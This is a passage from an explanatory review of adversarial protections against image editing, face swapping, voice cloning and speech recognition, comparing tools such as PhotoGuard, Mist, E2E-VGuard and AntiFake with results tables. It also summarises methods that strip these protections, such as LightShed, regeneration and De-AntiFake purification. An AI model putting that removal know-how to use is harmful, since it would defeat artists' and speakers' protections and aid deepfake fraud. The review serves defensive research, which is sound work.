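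Kim and colleagues tested the protections on a GAN, using portraits and the face-swapping network SimSwap. BlurGuard had an FID of 31.5, and five other protections had FIDs between 14.1 and 25.1. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perturbations remain effective across fundamentally different generators, but their other measures indicate the opposite. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the swaps made from BlurGuard portraits scored 0.98 against the swaps made from unprotected ones, so the face swaps succeeded despite the protection.

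This study and the one by Zhang, Gao and colleagues disagree on whether protections transfer from diffusion models to a GAN, but they agree on Mist, the one tool that appears in both. Mist had the lowest FID of all six protections on SimSwap. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from the test conditions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues judged whether an edit to a face still worked on uncleaned photographs. Kim and colleagues gave their own tool a larger perturbation budget, cleaned every picture first and put most weight on how far the whole set of outputs had moved. Because they report SimSwap results only after cleaning, a reader can't tell whether the perturbations failed to transfer or the cleaning removed them.

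### Protections from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on later versions

Park and colleagues tested whether a generator fine-tuned on protected photographs can still depict the person, which is closer to what a user cares about. Their score is the share of generated pictures in which software can find a face, multiplied by how closely those faces match the person's real face. A lower score means better protection.

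They also have a new way of disturbing the denoiser. Let r be the denoiser's error on a picture, n̂ − n. Fine-tuning corrects the model in proportion to r, so it seems natural to make r as large as possible, and AdvDM, an older tool, does this. Park and colleagues instead pick one target image, compute its error r_t and maximise

⟨r(x + d), r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

This is the part of the error that points in the direction of r_t. Maximising it makes every photograph push the model the same way during fine-tuning, so the model learns one consistent fault instead of a different one from each picture. Maximising only the size of the error raised the average error from 40.5 to 57.4 but lowered the face score only from 0.406 to 0.346. Maximising the error in one direction raised the average error less, to 52.1, but lowered the face score to 0.069. Park and colleagues then trained a network called PDM to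 produce such perturbations in about a second per photograph.

The transfer test used photographs of ten people, protected using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Two later versions of Stable Diffusion were then fine-tuned on the same protected files.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
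| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

PhotoGuard cuts the score by 58% on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but has no effect on SDXL. The other four older methods that Park and colleagues tried also fail on SDXL, scoring between 0.685 and 0.701, slightly above the score without protection. PDM still cuts the score on SDXL, but by 30% instead of 83%.

SDXL has a different encoder, denoiser and caption-reading networks. Park and colleagues explain that a perturbation designed for the old latent no longer matches the features it was optimised for. This is plausible, but all the components changed at once, so the test can't show which matters most. SDXL dates from 2023, so the older protections failed on a model that is already three years old.

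The result also casts doubt on whether the high FID scores of PhotoGuard and Mist on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which also have new encoders, show effective protection. The tasks differ, and editing may be easier to disturb than fine-tuning. But a protection can change an output greatly and still leave the person recognisable, and the FID score would still be high.

### Rebuilding old protections for new editors

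If a file's protection fails on a new generator, the protector can compute a new perturbation using that model. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, two editors built on diffusion transformers. A transformer divides the photograph into patches and calculates how much each part of its input should influence each patch of the new picture.

They computed every perturbation on the same editor they tested it on, so the protector had full access to that editor. The perturbation budget was 12/255. They used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures, with 15 editing instructions for each. A language model that can read images judged whether each edit had succeeded, and the table shows the share that did.

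| Protection | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Diff-PGD | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying as Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard's encoder attack barely changes the outcome even when it targets the right encoder, so a poor surrogate can't explain the result. Attacking the encoder worked on Stable Diffusion but was not enough here. Diff-PGD, which maximises the model's error during the edit, still prevents a good part of the edits.

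The other two methods are new and target the transformer's attention. Each patch of the new picture divides its attention among the typed instruction, the rest of the new picture and the original photograph, and the shares always add up to 1. DeContext lowers the photograph's share, which is meant to make the editor lose track of the person. This leaves more attention for the instruction, which the editor can then carry out while relying little on the photograph. DeContext also targets the average share over all patches. In one full-body picture, the face covers only 49 of 1,024 patches, so DeContext can lower the average mostly by reducing the share in background patches.

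Abdel Magid and colleagues' method does the opposite, raising the photograph's share of attention towards 1 in the first few layers. This leaves little attention for the instruction, so the editor tends to copy the photograph instead of changing it. On the full-body pictures in Kontext, 80.7% of edits still succeeded when attention to the photograph was lowered, compared with 5.1% when it was raised using the same layers, budget and number of steps.

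The general method therefore carries over to the new editors, but it needs a new objective for their architecture. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test whether the files still work after cleaning or on a third editor.

PhotoGuard may still offer some protection against these editors. On FIBO's full-body pictures, it lowered the similarity between the original face and the edited one from 0.84 to 0.46. However, the judge, which was supposed to check that the person's identity had survived, still accepted 81.3% of the edits. Someone afraid of a recognisable fake might care more about the face score, but the two measures disagree too much to rely on either alone.

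### How long does the protection last?

As with faces, a posted picture stays fixed while people who want to misuse it can keep trying to remove its protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that recognises protected artwork and removes the perturbation. The program detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it works against Glaze. Like the detector for Fawkes and LowKey pictures, it learned from examples that anyone can make with the public tools.

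If a company detects Nightshade pictures and throws them all out, many artists get what they want, since the company no longer trains on their work. But the tool is defeated if the company cleans the pictures and uses them. LightShed's code is available only to researchers who request it.

Limiting access to one program may not help much, because Pleimling and colleagues needed only general image-to-image models, which turn one picture into another, to attack six schemes in eight case studies. Two of the schemes, Mist and UnGANable, try to prevent misuse, with UnGANable protecting faces from GAN editing. The other four mark pictures so that their owners can identify or trace them later. The table shows the result for the model that Pleimling and colleagues found best suited to each scheme.

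| Scheme | What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 77.8% |
| Mist | Imitations with Van Gogh among the three likeliest styles | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN | Generated pictures traced to protected training data | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
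| VINE | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

UnGANable was especially fragile, since simple smoothing alone restored 63% of the matches. Larger and newer models usually removed more of the protection, so the problem has probably grown since. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen UnGANable by including one of their removal models in the search for the perturbation. The protection survived in about 17% of the 17 pictures.

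The Mist result is less clear than the 74.6% figure suggests. Van Gogh was the most likely style for only 4.1% of the imitations, and the main comparison has no score for a model trained on unaltered paintings, so it is hard to say how much of the style had come back.

In another experiment, participants comparing generated pictures of cats preferred those from unprotected training data to those from Mist-protected data cleaned with LightShed in over 85% of comparisons. They showed no significant preference between pictures from unprotected data and pictures from data that still carried the Mist perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails against Mist, but Mist had little visible effect for LightShed to remove, so LightShed may simply have damaged the pictures. The study had only 15 participants, and it doesn't show that Mist withstands LightShed.

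Images often lose their protection without anyone deliberately removing it. Park and colleagues saved protected faces as ordinary JPEG files, as many websites do automatically, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The face score for PhotoGuard-protected photographs rose from 0.172 to 0.408, almost the same as the 0.420 for unprotected photographs.

### What the tool makers reply

Pleimling and colleagues told the makers of all six schemes about their findings before submitting the study. Developers of newer tools have responded to the removal problem in their own papers, with approaches ranging from better perturbations to a change of strategy.

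BlurGuard is an attempt at the former. Kim and colleagues report that it keeps 92.9% of its effect after the most damaging of their seven removal methods, while four older tools keep between 38.5% and 48.4%. These percentages overstate BlurGuard's advantage because its effect is weaker to begin with. Its FID, where higher means stronger protection, falls from 116.2 to 107.9, while PhotoGuard's falls from 202.0 to 92.2. After removal, BlurGuard still leads the best older tool, AdvDM, by 107.9 to 98.3, a much smaller gap than in the percentages. Kim and colleagues concede that no perturbation helps once an unprotected copy of the picture is in circulation, and they suggest that providers could also block unverified users from editing models.

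Park and colleagues trained PDM on pictures altered by compression, resizing and added noise. After JPEG compression, its face score was 0.123, far better than any other tool's. The advantage disappeared when a large image model regenerated the photographs. After one such treatment, all the tools scored between 0.404 and 0.413, and unprotected photographs scored 0.408. Park and colleagues acknowledge that regeneration removes most of the protection of every method they tested, and they don't know whether more training would help.

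Another approach involves the companies that release generators. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, modified the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that a picture protected with Mist comes out as a high-contrast pattern. The perturbation no longer has to disrupt the model on its own, because the provider has trained the model to react to it. The modification increased the distance between edits of protected and unprotected pictures from 0.225 to 0.751.

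Anyone who downloads the model can remove this reaction with further training. One round was enough for the basic version. Kang and colleagues hardened another version against such training, and it still scored 0.622 after twenty rounds, but it reproduced ordinary pictures less faithfully for every user. They describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The approach also works only if nobody can get the unmodified weights, so it cannot be used for the many generators that people have already downloaded.

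## Voice cloning

A voice-cloning system produces new speech in a particular person's voice, often from a recording only a few seconds long. Criminals already use such systems. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which scammers imitated a company's finance chief on a call and got an employee to transfer $25 million. Of the countermeasures against facial recognition, only the method of protecting photographs can carry over to voice cloning, which is the fullest test of whether that method works on sound.

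### How a cloning system copies a voice

Most cloning systems contain a speaker encoder, whose embedding of a voice ideally depends on who is speaking and not on the words. Fan and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the encoder. A text-to-speech system uses the embedding to turn typed text into a spectrogram of how the person might say it. A voice conversion system takes the words from a recording of someone else instead. In both cases, a final network called the vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

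Zero-shot voice cloning systems need only a short sample of the voice and no further training. Other systems fine-tune on a few minutes of speech, which usually gives a closer copy. Fine-tuning also requires a transcript of each recording, from which the model learns how the person pronounces words. People who scrape recordings from video sites rarely have transcripts, so they generate them with a speech recogniser, as commercial cloning services do on their own servers. This process, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call end-to-end cloning in *E2E-VGuard*, gives the protector a second component to disrupt, the speech recogniser.

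Two scores measure the result. Speaker similarity compares embeddings of the real and the cloned voice, produced by a separate network trained to verify speakers. It is at most 1, and a common threshold for accepting two recordings as the same speaker is 0.25. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript of the cloned speech, divided by the number of words in the intended text, so it can exceed 100%. A high rate means the cloned speech is hard to understand.

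### Four tools

Later studies call the method of Huang and colleagues AttackVC. It uses the encoder of one cloning system to compute a perturbation and limits how much any value in the spectrogram can change.

AntiFake, from 2023, uses several encoders at once. Like Fawkes, it moves the user's recording towards a decoy, here a very different voice chosen from a collection of other speakers.

SafeSpeech disrupts training by producing unlearnable examples. It computes a perturbation on a surrogate text-to-speech model, using the errors the model would normally learn from. A further term in the objective keeps the speech intelligible to people. SafeSpeech comes largely from the group that later built E2E-VGuard.

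E2E-VGuard attacks the voice and the transcript together. It looks for an altered recording x′ that minimises

L_asr(x′) + 500 · L_fea(x′) + 0.005 · L_psy(x′)

A recording is a long list of numbers between −1 and 1, and no number may change by more than 8/255, or about 0.03. The second term handles the voice. In the untargeted version it is

L_fea(x′) = Σ cos(E_i(x), E_i(x′)) + cos(M(x), M(x′))

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings, the E_i are five encoders, and M is a traditional summary of the sound's spectrum that involves no neural network. Minimising the sum moves the recording away from the original voice in all six descriptions at once. The targeted version moves it towards the voice of a dissimilar speaker, as AntiFake does.

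The first term, L_asr, makes a speech recogniser transcribe the recording as a chosen wrong text. Zhang and colleagues choose readable text so that an operator who glances at the transcripts won't notice anything odd. A model fine-tuned on these pairs of sound and text learns the wrong pronunciation.

### What sound required

The third term, L_psy, replaces the visual distortion budgets of the image tools with one based on hearing. A loud sound makes fainter sounds at similar frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. E2E-VGuard calculates how loud an added sound could be at each frequency f before a listener would hear it over the original speech. If this threshold is θ(f) and the perturbation's level is p(f), the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

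max(0, p(f) − θ(f))

One penalty applies only to perturbation above the threshold, so the software can hide most of the perturbation where the speech is loud. Another limits the perturbation's overall size. When Zhang and colleagues removed both penalties, speaker similarity on GPT-SoVITS, a popular open-source cloning system, fell from 0.123 to 0.081, but the sound quality of the protected recordings also fell, from 1.95 to 1.54 on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5.

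Even with both penalties, people can hear the difference. In a test, 36 volunteers rated protected recordings 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the originals 4.8. Zhang and colleagues say they want protected recordings to remain usable, not to sound identical to the originals. The difference is acceptable in a voice message but perhaps not in a song or an audiobook.

Using several encoders addresses the surrogate problem, as LowKey did with four face models. AttackVC's very different results in two studies show why this is useful. Fan and colleagues computed AttackVC's perturbations on the same cloning system they tested, and a speaker verifier accepted only 10.8% of the clones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, AttackVC lowered similarity on GPT-SoVITS only from 0.685 to 0.636. Zhang and colleagues list no technique in AttackVC for reaching unseen models, and a poor surrogate is the most likely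 reason for the weak result.

Using several encoders reduces the problem but does not solve it. Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake on four cloning systems it had used to compute its perturbations and two it had not. The verifier accepted between 1.9% and 5.9% of the clones from the four known systems. For the two unseen systems, it accepted 33.1% of the clones from SeedVC and 43.3% of those from OpenVoice.

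Many newer cloning systems contain a large language model, which works with discrete tokens, so a tokeniser first replaces each short stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed list. This step could erase a small perturbation, just as rounding can erase a small change to a number. Zhang and colleagues added the spectral summary M partly to change the tokens as well.

It isn't clear that the term M was necessary. E2E-VGuard includes no test with only M removed, so M's contribution is unknown, and AntiFake works on these systems without such a term. On seven cloning systems with language models, none of which were in E2E-VGuard's set of encoders, average similarity was 0.60 without protection, 0.22 with AntiFake and 0.16 with untargeted E2E-VGuard. One reason may be that the tokens mostly carry rhythm and meaning. In systems such as CosyVoice, a separate part of the model supplies the sound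 of the voice, and it still relies on an ordinary embedding.

### How well the tools work

Zhang and colleagues tested E2E-VGuard on 16 open cloning systems and three commercial ones. In their main comparison, they fine-tuned six of the open systems on protected recordings of one English speaker. The table shows the sound quality of the protected recordings and the speaker similarity for three of the six systems, where lower similarity means better protection.

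| Protection | GPT-SoVITS | CosyVoice | Llasa-8B | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.643 | – |
| AttackVC | 0.636 | 0.688 | 0.593 | 3.89 |
| AntiFake | 0.149 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 1.76 |
| SafeSpeech | 0.339 | 0.459 | 0.269 | 1.41 |
| E2E-VGuard, untargeted | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.134 | 1.95 |
| E2E-VGuard, targeted | 0.284 | 0.375 | 0.310 | 2.32 |

AttackVC keeps the sound quality high but hardly protects the voice. AntiFake protects it well but greatly reduces sound quality. E2E-VGuard protects slightly better and sounds slightly better than AntiFake, but its sound quality is still only half of AttackVC's.

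The comparison favours E2E-VGuard on four of the six systems, GPT-SoVITS, CosyVoice, VITS and StyleTTS2, because it used their encoders to compute its perturbations. The other two, both versions of Llasa, are therefore the better test of transfer. On these, untargeted E2E-VGuard still gave the lowest similarity, with 0.155 on the smaller model and 0.134 on the larger one, against 0.250 and 0.284 for AntiFake. Three further systems have no separate speaker encoder and take the voice directly from the sample recording. On one of them, F5-TTS, untargeted E2E-VGuard lowered similarity from 0.676 to 0.053.

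The attack on pronunciation depends more on fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the word error rate with untargeted E2E-VGuard was between 22% and 96% on the six systems. On the seven zero-shot systems with language models, the average was also 22%, but two systems account for most of that, and the rate stayed below 10% on the other five. A clone from one of those five speaks clearly, but its voice doesn't match the original speaker's. That may stop a fraud that depends on a familiar voice, but it doesn't help when the victim has never heard the person speak.

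The commercial test is closest to what a user faces, because nobody outside the companies can see the models. Zhang and colleagues uploaded recordings to cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. Average similarity was 0.689 with unprotected recordings and 0.203 with recordings protected by E2E-VGuard. This is a large drop on systems that were not used to compute the perturbation, and it is the best evidence so far that the method carries over from faces to voices outside the laboratory.

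An average of 0.203 is below the threshold of 0.25, but some clones may still exceed it. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeSpeech and several other protections against 18 open zero-shot cloning systems, using recordings of 40 speakers. Where SafeSpeech left average similarities between 0.18 and 0.24, a verifier still accepted between 26% and 47% of the clones. If scores on the commercial services vary as much, perhaps a third of attempts to clone a protected voice would still succeed.

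The next table shows results from Jin and colleagues for six of the 18 systems. The first three columns of numbers are average similarities.

| Cloning system | Unaltered | Random noise | SafeSpeech | Clones accepted, unaltered | Clones accepted, SafeSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 97% | 69% |
| IndexTTS | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 97% | 73% |
| MGM-Omni | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 93% | 38% |
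| FishSpeech | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 91% | 47% |
| PlayDiffusion | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 94% | 26% |
| F5-TTS | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 94% | 36% |

SafeSpeech lowers similarity on all 18 systems in the table, but random noise does as well or better on about half of them. The noise had roughly twice the power of the SafeSpeech perturbation. Even so, much of SafeSpeech's effect on zero-shot systems seems to come simply from making the recording noisy. An automatic estimate of how natural the recordings sound supports this, with similar scores for SafeSpeech (1.48) and noise (1.39).

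SafeSpeech was not designed for zero-shot cloning. It did much better in Zhang and colleagues' test on VITS, which can copy a new voice only by fine-tuning. In that test, it lowered similarity from 0.710 to 0.180 and raised the word error rate from 8% to 106%.

The results from Jin and colleagues also bear on E2E-VGuard, whose developers never compared it with random noise. Relative to the speech, its perturbation has about one-seventeenth the power of the noise in the table. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop on the commercial services, though only a direct comparison could show how much of the drop it explains.

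Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask their volunteers whether the clones sounded like the speaker, only whether the cloned speech matched the intended text. The volunteers found a match for 99% of the clones made from recordings protected with AntiFake, 51% with untargeted E2E-VGuard and 8% with the targeted version. Making cloned speech hard to follow is a real benefit, because fraudsters have little use for speech that nobody understands. But the evidence that the voice itself no longer deceives people comes only from software.

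### A worked example: a perturbation aimed at the transcript

Zhang and colleagues optimised each term of E2E-VGuard's objective separately and fine-tuned two cloning systems on the perturbed speech. This makes it possible to test whether a perturbation designed to fool a speech recogniser also protects the voice. The last column gives the ratio of speech to perturbation in decibels, so lower values mean a stronger perturbation.

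| Perturbation aimed at | GPT-SoVITS, word error rate | GPT-SoVITS, similarity | VITS, word error rate | VITS, similarity | Speech relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 3.4% | 0.685 | 7.8% | 0.710 | – |
| Speech recognition only | 65.4% | 0.409 | 101.4% | 0.177 | 15.1 dB |
| Voice only | 49.1% | 0.124 | 94.9% | 0.102 | 13.7 dB |
| Both, with hearing limits | 66.5% | 0.123 | 95.7% | 0.106 | 18.5 dB |

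On GPT-SoVITS, the full method lowers similarity from 0.685 to 0.123, a drop of 0.562. The perturbation aimed only at speech recognition lowers it to 0.409, which is 49% of the full drop. On VITS, it achieves 88% of the full drop. A perturbation that was never optimised against a speaker encoder thus seems to provide about half of the protection on GPT-SoVITS and most of it on VITS.

These shares don't measure the amount of transfer. The recognition-only perturbation was 3.5 decibels stronger than the full one, so it had about 2.2 times the power. Jin and colleagues found that plain noise can lower similarity considerably, although their noise was much louder. Without a noise control at the same level, nobody can tell how much of the 0.276 comes from fooling the recogniser.

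Fine-tuning adds another complication because the wrong transcripts go into the training data. A model trained on mismatched sound and text may become worse at everything, including imitating the voice. In that case the perturbation would lower similarity without affecting the speaker encoder. The user would still be protected, but only until the operator had correct transcripts or used a zero-shot system.

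Zhang and colleagues tested correct transcripts only with the full perturbation. With those transcripts, the untargeted version gave a similarity of 0.278 and a word error rate of 74% on GPT-SoVITS, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on wrong text. Running the same experiment with the recognition-only perturbation would have separated the two explanations, but it would have needed repeated runs because the scores vary. For what appears to be the same untargeted set-up on GPT-SoVITS, they report a similarity of 0.123 in one experiment and 0.074 in another.

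The example shows that working toward either goal helps with the other. The voice-only perturbation makes nearly half of the words wrong on GPT-SoVITS. The full method matches or nearly matches the better single-purpose perturbation on every score while adding less noise.

### Compression, re-recording and denoising

E2E-VGuard survived compression better than PhotoGuard did. After MP3 compression, voice similarity on GPT-SoVITS was 0.154, and across 13 kinds of ordinary processing it never rose above 0.229. Pronunciation recovered more than the voice did. MP3 compression lowered the word error rate from 69% to 42%.

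Zhang and colleagues also played ten protected recordings through loudspeakers and re-recorded them on phones about a metre away. Clones made from these copies had an average similarity of 0.068, compared with 0.485 for re-recorded speech without protection. The perturbation still worked after playback and re-recording, so it doesn't depend on exact values in the file.

General-purpose audio denoisers work a little better. After one was applied, similarity on GPT-SoVITS was 0.243 and the word error rate had dropped to 23%. The cloned speech was mostly understandable again, but the voice was close to the verifier's acceptance threshold.

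Jin and colleagues tried the same kind of denoiser on SPEC, the core of SafeSpeech without the term that preserves sound quality. Denoising helped some of the 18 cloning systems slightly, but most still produced worse copies than from unprotected recordings.

Their measurements of the recordings themselves suggest why. Denoising raised the estimated naturalness of the protected recordings from 1.40 to 3.23 but lowered their similarity to the speaker's original recordings from 0.59 to 0.51. The denoiser removed the audible noise along with some of what makes the voice recognisable.

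### Why De-AntiFake reaches the opposite result

Fan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can overcome most protections of this kind. They tested AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard (another tool with a limit based on hearing) on six cloning systems. They started with clones of unprotected speech that at least one of two speaker verifiers had accepted. The table shows the share of clones that the first verifier accepted after the recordings were protected and, in the later columns, then cleaned.

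| Protection | No cleaning | Simple signal processing | Best existing purification | Purification built for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% | 18.6% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 36.6% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% | 26.2% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

The second verifier accepted even more of the clones after the last treatment, 76% to 86%. In a listening test with 20 participants and 800 comparisons, people also judged that clones from the cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones from protected ones.

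The two studies are compatible because they tested different ways of removing the protection. Jin and colleagues used one general denoiser, designed to remove traffic or background chatter. Fan and colleagues used methods designed to remove adversarial perturbations, including one of their own that also tries to restore the details a cloning system needs. The studies agree where they overlap. Simple processing barely helped against AntiFake, and one of the more elaborate existing methods reduced the share of accepted clones from 15.2% to 3.7%.

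Fan and colleagues' explanation also fits Jin and colleagues' measurements. Researchers developed most earlier purification methods for classifiers, which can lose fine detail and still recognise a word or tell one speaker from another. A cloning system has to reproduce that detail, so if purification removes it, the cloned voice is poor even though the perturbation is gone. Voice protections therefore seemed stronger than they were, partly because the available purification methods were poorly suited to cloning, a weakness that Fan and colleagues' method addresses.

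Fan and colleagues tested protections other than SafeSpeech and SPEC, so their results don't prove that an attacker could restore a voice from recordings protected by either one. The failure of one denoiser also doesn't suggest that SPEC would withstand a specialised method.

Fan and colleagues also tested a protector who knew every detail of the cloning system and the purification method. They recomputed AttackVC's perturbations with purification included in the search, but the second verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones. A better defence may still be possible, because the search had to rely on approximate gradients and covered only one protection and one cloning system. But real protectors know far less about their opponents than this one did.

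E2E-VGuard's developers tested it against general denoisers, common processing and re-recording, but not against this kind of opponent. Their results are reassuring for someone worried about a casual imitator using a downloaded program. The purification results for AntiFake are more relevant to someone whose voice is worth $25 million to a fraudster.

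## Speech recognition

An agency that intercepts phone calls could never hire enough people to listen to them all, but it can use speech recognition software to transcribe them and then search the text for keywords. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a tool for people who want to avoid this. The person at the other end of the call should still understand the speaker, while the eavesdropper's software produces the wrong text.

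Sometimes the recording must also stay useful to a machine. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) deals with recordings that doctors share to detect dementia. The goal is to make transcription and speaker identification fail while preserving the rhythm and melody of the speech, which carry signs of the disease.

To apply the method used for faces and voices to speech recognition, the protector optimizes the error in the transcript instead of the distance between embeddings. E2E-VGuard also optimizes a term for the transcript, but only to disrupt the training of voice cloners.

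### From sound to text

A recording often contains 16,000 numbers for each second of speech. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of recogniser that researchers had attacked most often until then. The software cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames. For each frame, a hand-designed formula computes spectral features, a few numbers that summarise which frequencies the sound contains. A neural network then assigns a character to every frame, which gives a string such as "hheellllo bbbboooob". The software merges the repeated characters into words and the words into a sentence, here "hello bob".

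The network in this design is usually recurrent, meaning it passes information from one frame to the next, so the character it assigns to a sound also depends on earlier sounds. Many newer recognisers learn their own features from the raw recording. OpenAI's Whisper still starts from a spectrogram, but it writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from more than 50,000, based on the sound and the text it has already written.

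A targeted perturbation makes the recogniser output one particular sentence, t. The usual recipe is to choose d to minimise

‖d‖² + L(f(x + d), t)

where x is the recording, f is the recogniser and L is the error it would normally learn from. The first part keeps the perturbation quiet. An untargeted perturbation only has to make the transcript differ from what the speaker said.

### Why chosen sentences rarely transferred

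Earlier research had found that targeted perturbations almost never transfer between speech recognisers, even those with the same design and training data. To find out why, Abdullah and colleagues began with DeepSpeech, a full-size recogniser. Transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they couldn't measure the effect of any single component.

They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for one-second clips of the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies with the same design, data and random seed. On average, the copies recognised 95% of clips correctly.

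The researchers took clips that all five copies recognised and perturbed each digit towards each of the other eight. They ran the search for 500 steps, saved a version every 50 steps, and made sure that the surrogate assigned the wrong digit with more than 99% confidence. They tested the resulting 4,050 clips on the four copies other than the surrogate, which output the chosen digit 42% of the time. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time and trained five new copies for each change.

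| Set-up | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original small recogniser | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned features instead of hand-made spectral features | 60% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 different words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

Whether a countermeasure against facial recognition carries over to speech recognition depends mostly on the recogniser's output. If the recogniser gives the whole clip one label, the countermeasure has to change only that label. If it labels every frame, the countermeasure can produce a chosen word only when nearly all the frames are given the characters that word needs, and a few stray frames can turn "cat" into "hat".

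Sound itself is not the obstacle to transfer. When the researchers fed pictures through the speech pipeline as one long row of pixels, the pictures transferred less well than speech, whereas an ordinary image classifier with about as many weights reached 100%.

Multiplying the probabilities for each digit explains most of the effect of length. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

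The experiment only partly explains how full-size systems behave. The five copies also agreed with each other less often on the harder tasks, on 86% to 87% of clips instead of 92%, which probably accounts for part of the drop. When the researchers trained full-size recognisers without a recurrent network, on about 1,000 hours of speech, no perturbations transferred. They concluded that real recognisers would probably continue to resist targeted transfer, because any general recogniser must handle long sequences and a large vocabulary.

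### Any wrong transcript will do

Abdullah and colleagues counted a transfer only if the other recogniser output the chosen word. If a perturbation meant to turn "nine" into "two" produced "four" instead, they counted it as a failure. It would still have protected the speaker, because people who want to keep a conversation private rarely care which wrong words the eavesdropper gets. Long sentences also help the speaker, since they contain more words to get wrong.

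Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, measured how well untargeted attacks built on DeepSpeech2, an older, recurrent speech recogniser, transfer to other systems. They perturbed 200 clips with three existing methods and counted a success when more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. The attacks had modest success on Whisper and on commercial services from Alibaba and iFlytek, with rates from 5% to 38.5%.

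The researchers then added a term to the objective:

1 − cos(E(x + d), E(x_t))

Here x_t is a recording of someone saying the target sentence, and E is one of the lower layers of WavLM, a general speech model. Lower layers represent basic sound patterns, which differ less between recognisers than the more abstract features in higher layers. Adding this term raised the success rates to between 27.5% and 64.5%.

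For one of the three methods, the extra term doubled or tripled the success rates while barely changing the loudness of the perturbation. The gain therefore comes from the shape of the perturbation rather than from added noise. However, the speech in those clips had less than eight times the power of the perturbation, and an automatic quality score rated them 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, a quality few people would accept for their own voice on a phone call.

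### Recognisers that share their pretraining

Since about 2020, many developers have trained speech recognisers in two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) that perturbations transfer much better between recognisers trained this way.

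They perturbed 85 clips of three to seven seconds to make recognisers transcribe each one as a randomly chosen sentence of similar length. They used two pretrained recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, as surrogates, and a third to decide when to stop the search. The perturbation had about a thousandth of the power of the speech. They tested the clips on 12 other recognisers. Targeted success is the share of the chosen sentence that appeared in the transcript, and untargeted success is the word error rate, capped at 100%.

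| Recognisers tested | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same or similar speech | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other collections of speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The last row matters most for protection. Those four recognisers output hardly any of the chosen words, so the perturbations failed by Abdullah and colleagues' standard. But three of the four, which normally get at most 3.5% of words wrong, got between 63% and 91% wrong on the perturbed clips.

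To check that pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without it. They measured targeted success in characters, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already match by 15% to 20%. Success was 25% to 47% between pretrained versions that had learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed speech. It never exceeded about 11% between a pretrained version and one without pretraining, and it reached only 19% to 23% between two versions without pretraining, barely more than chance.

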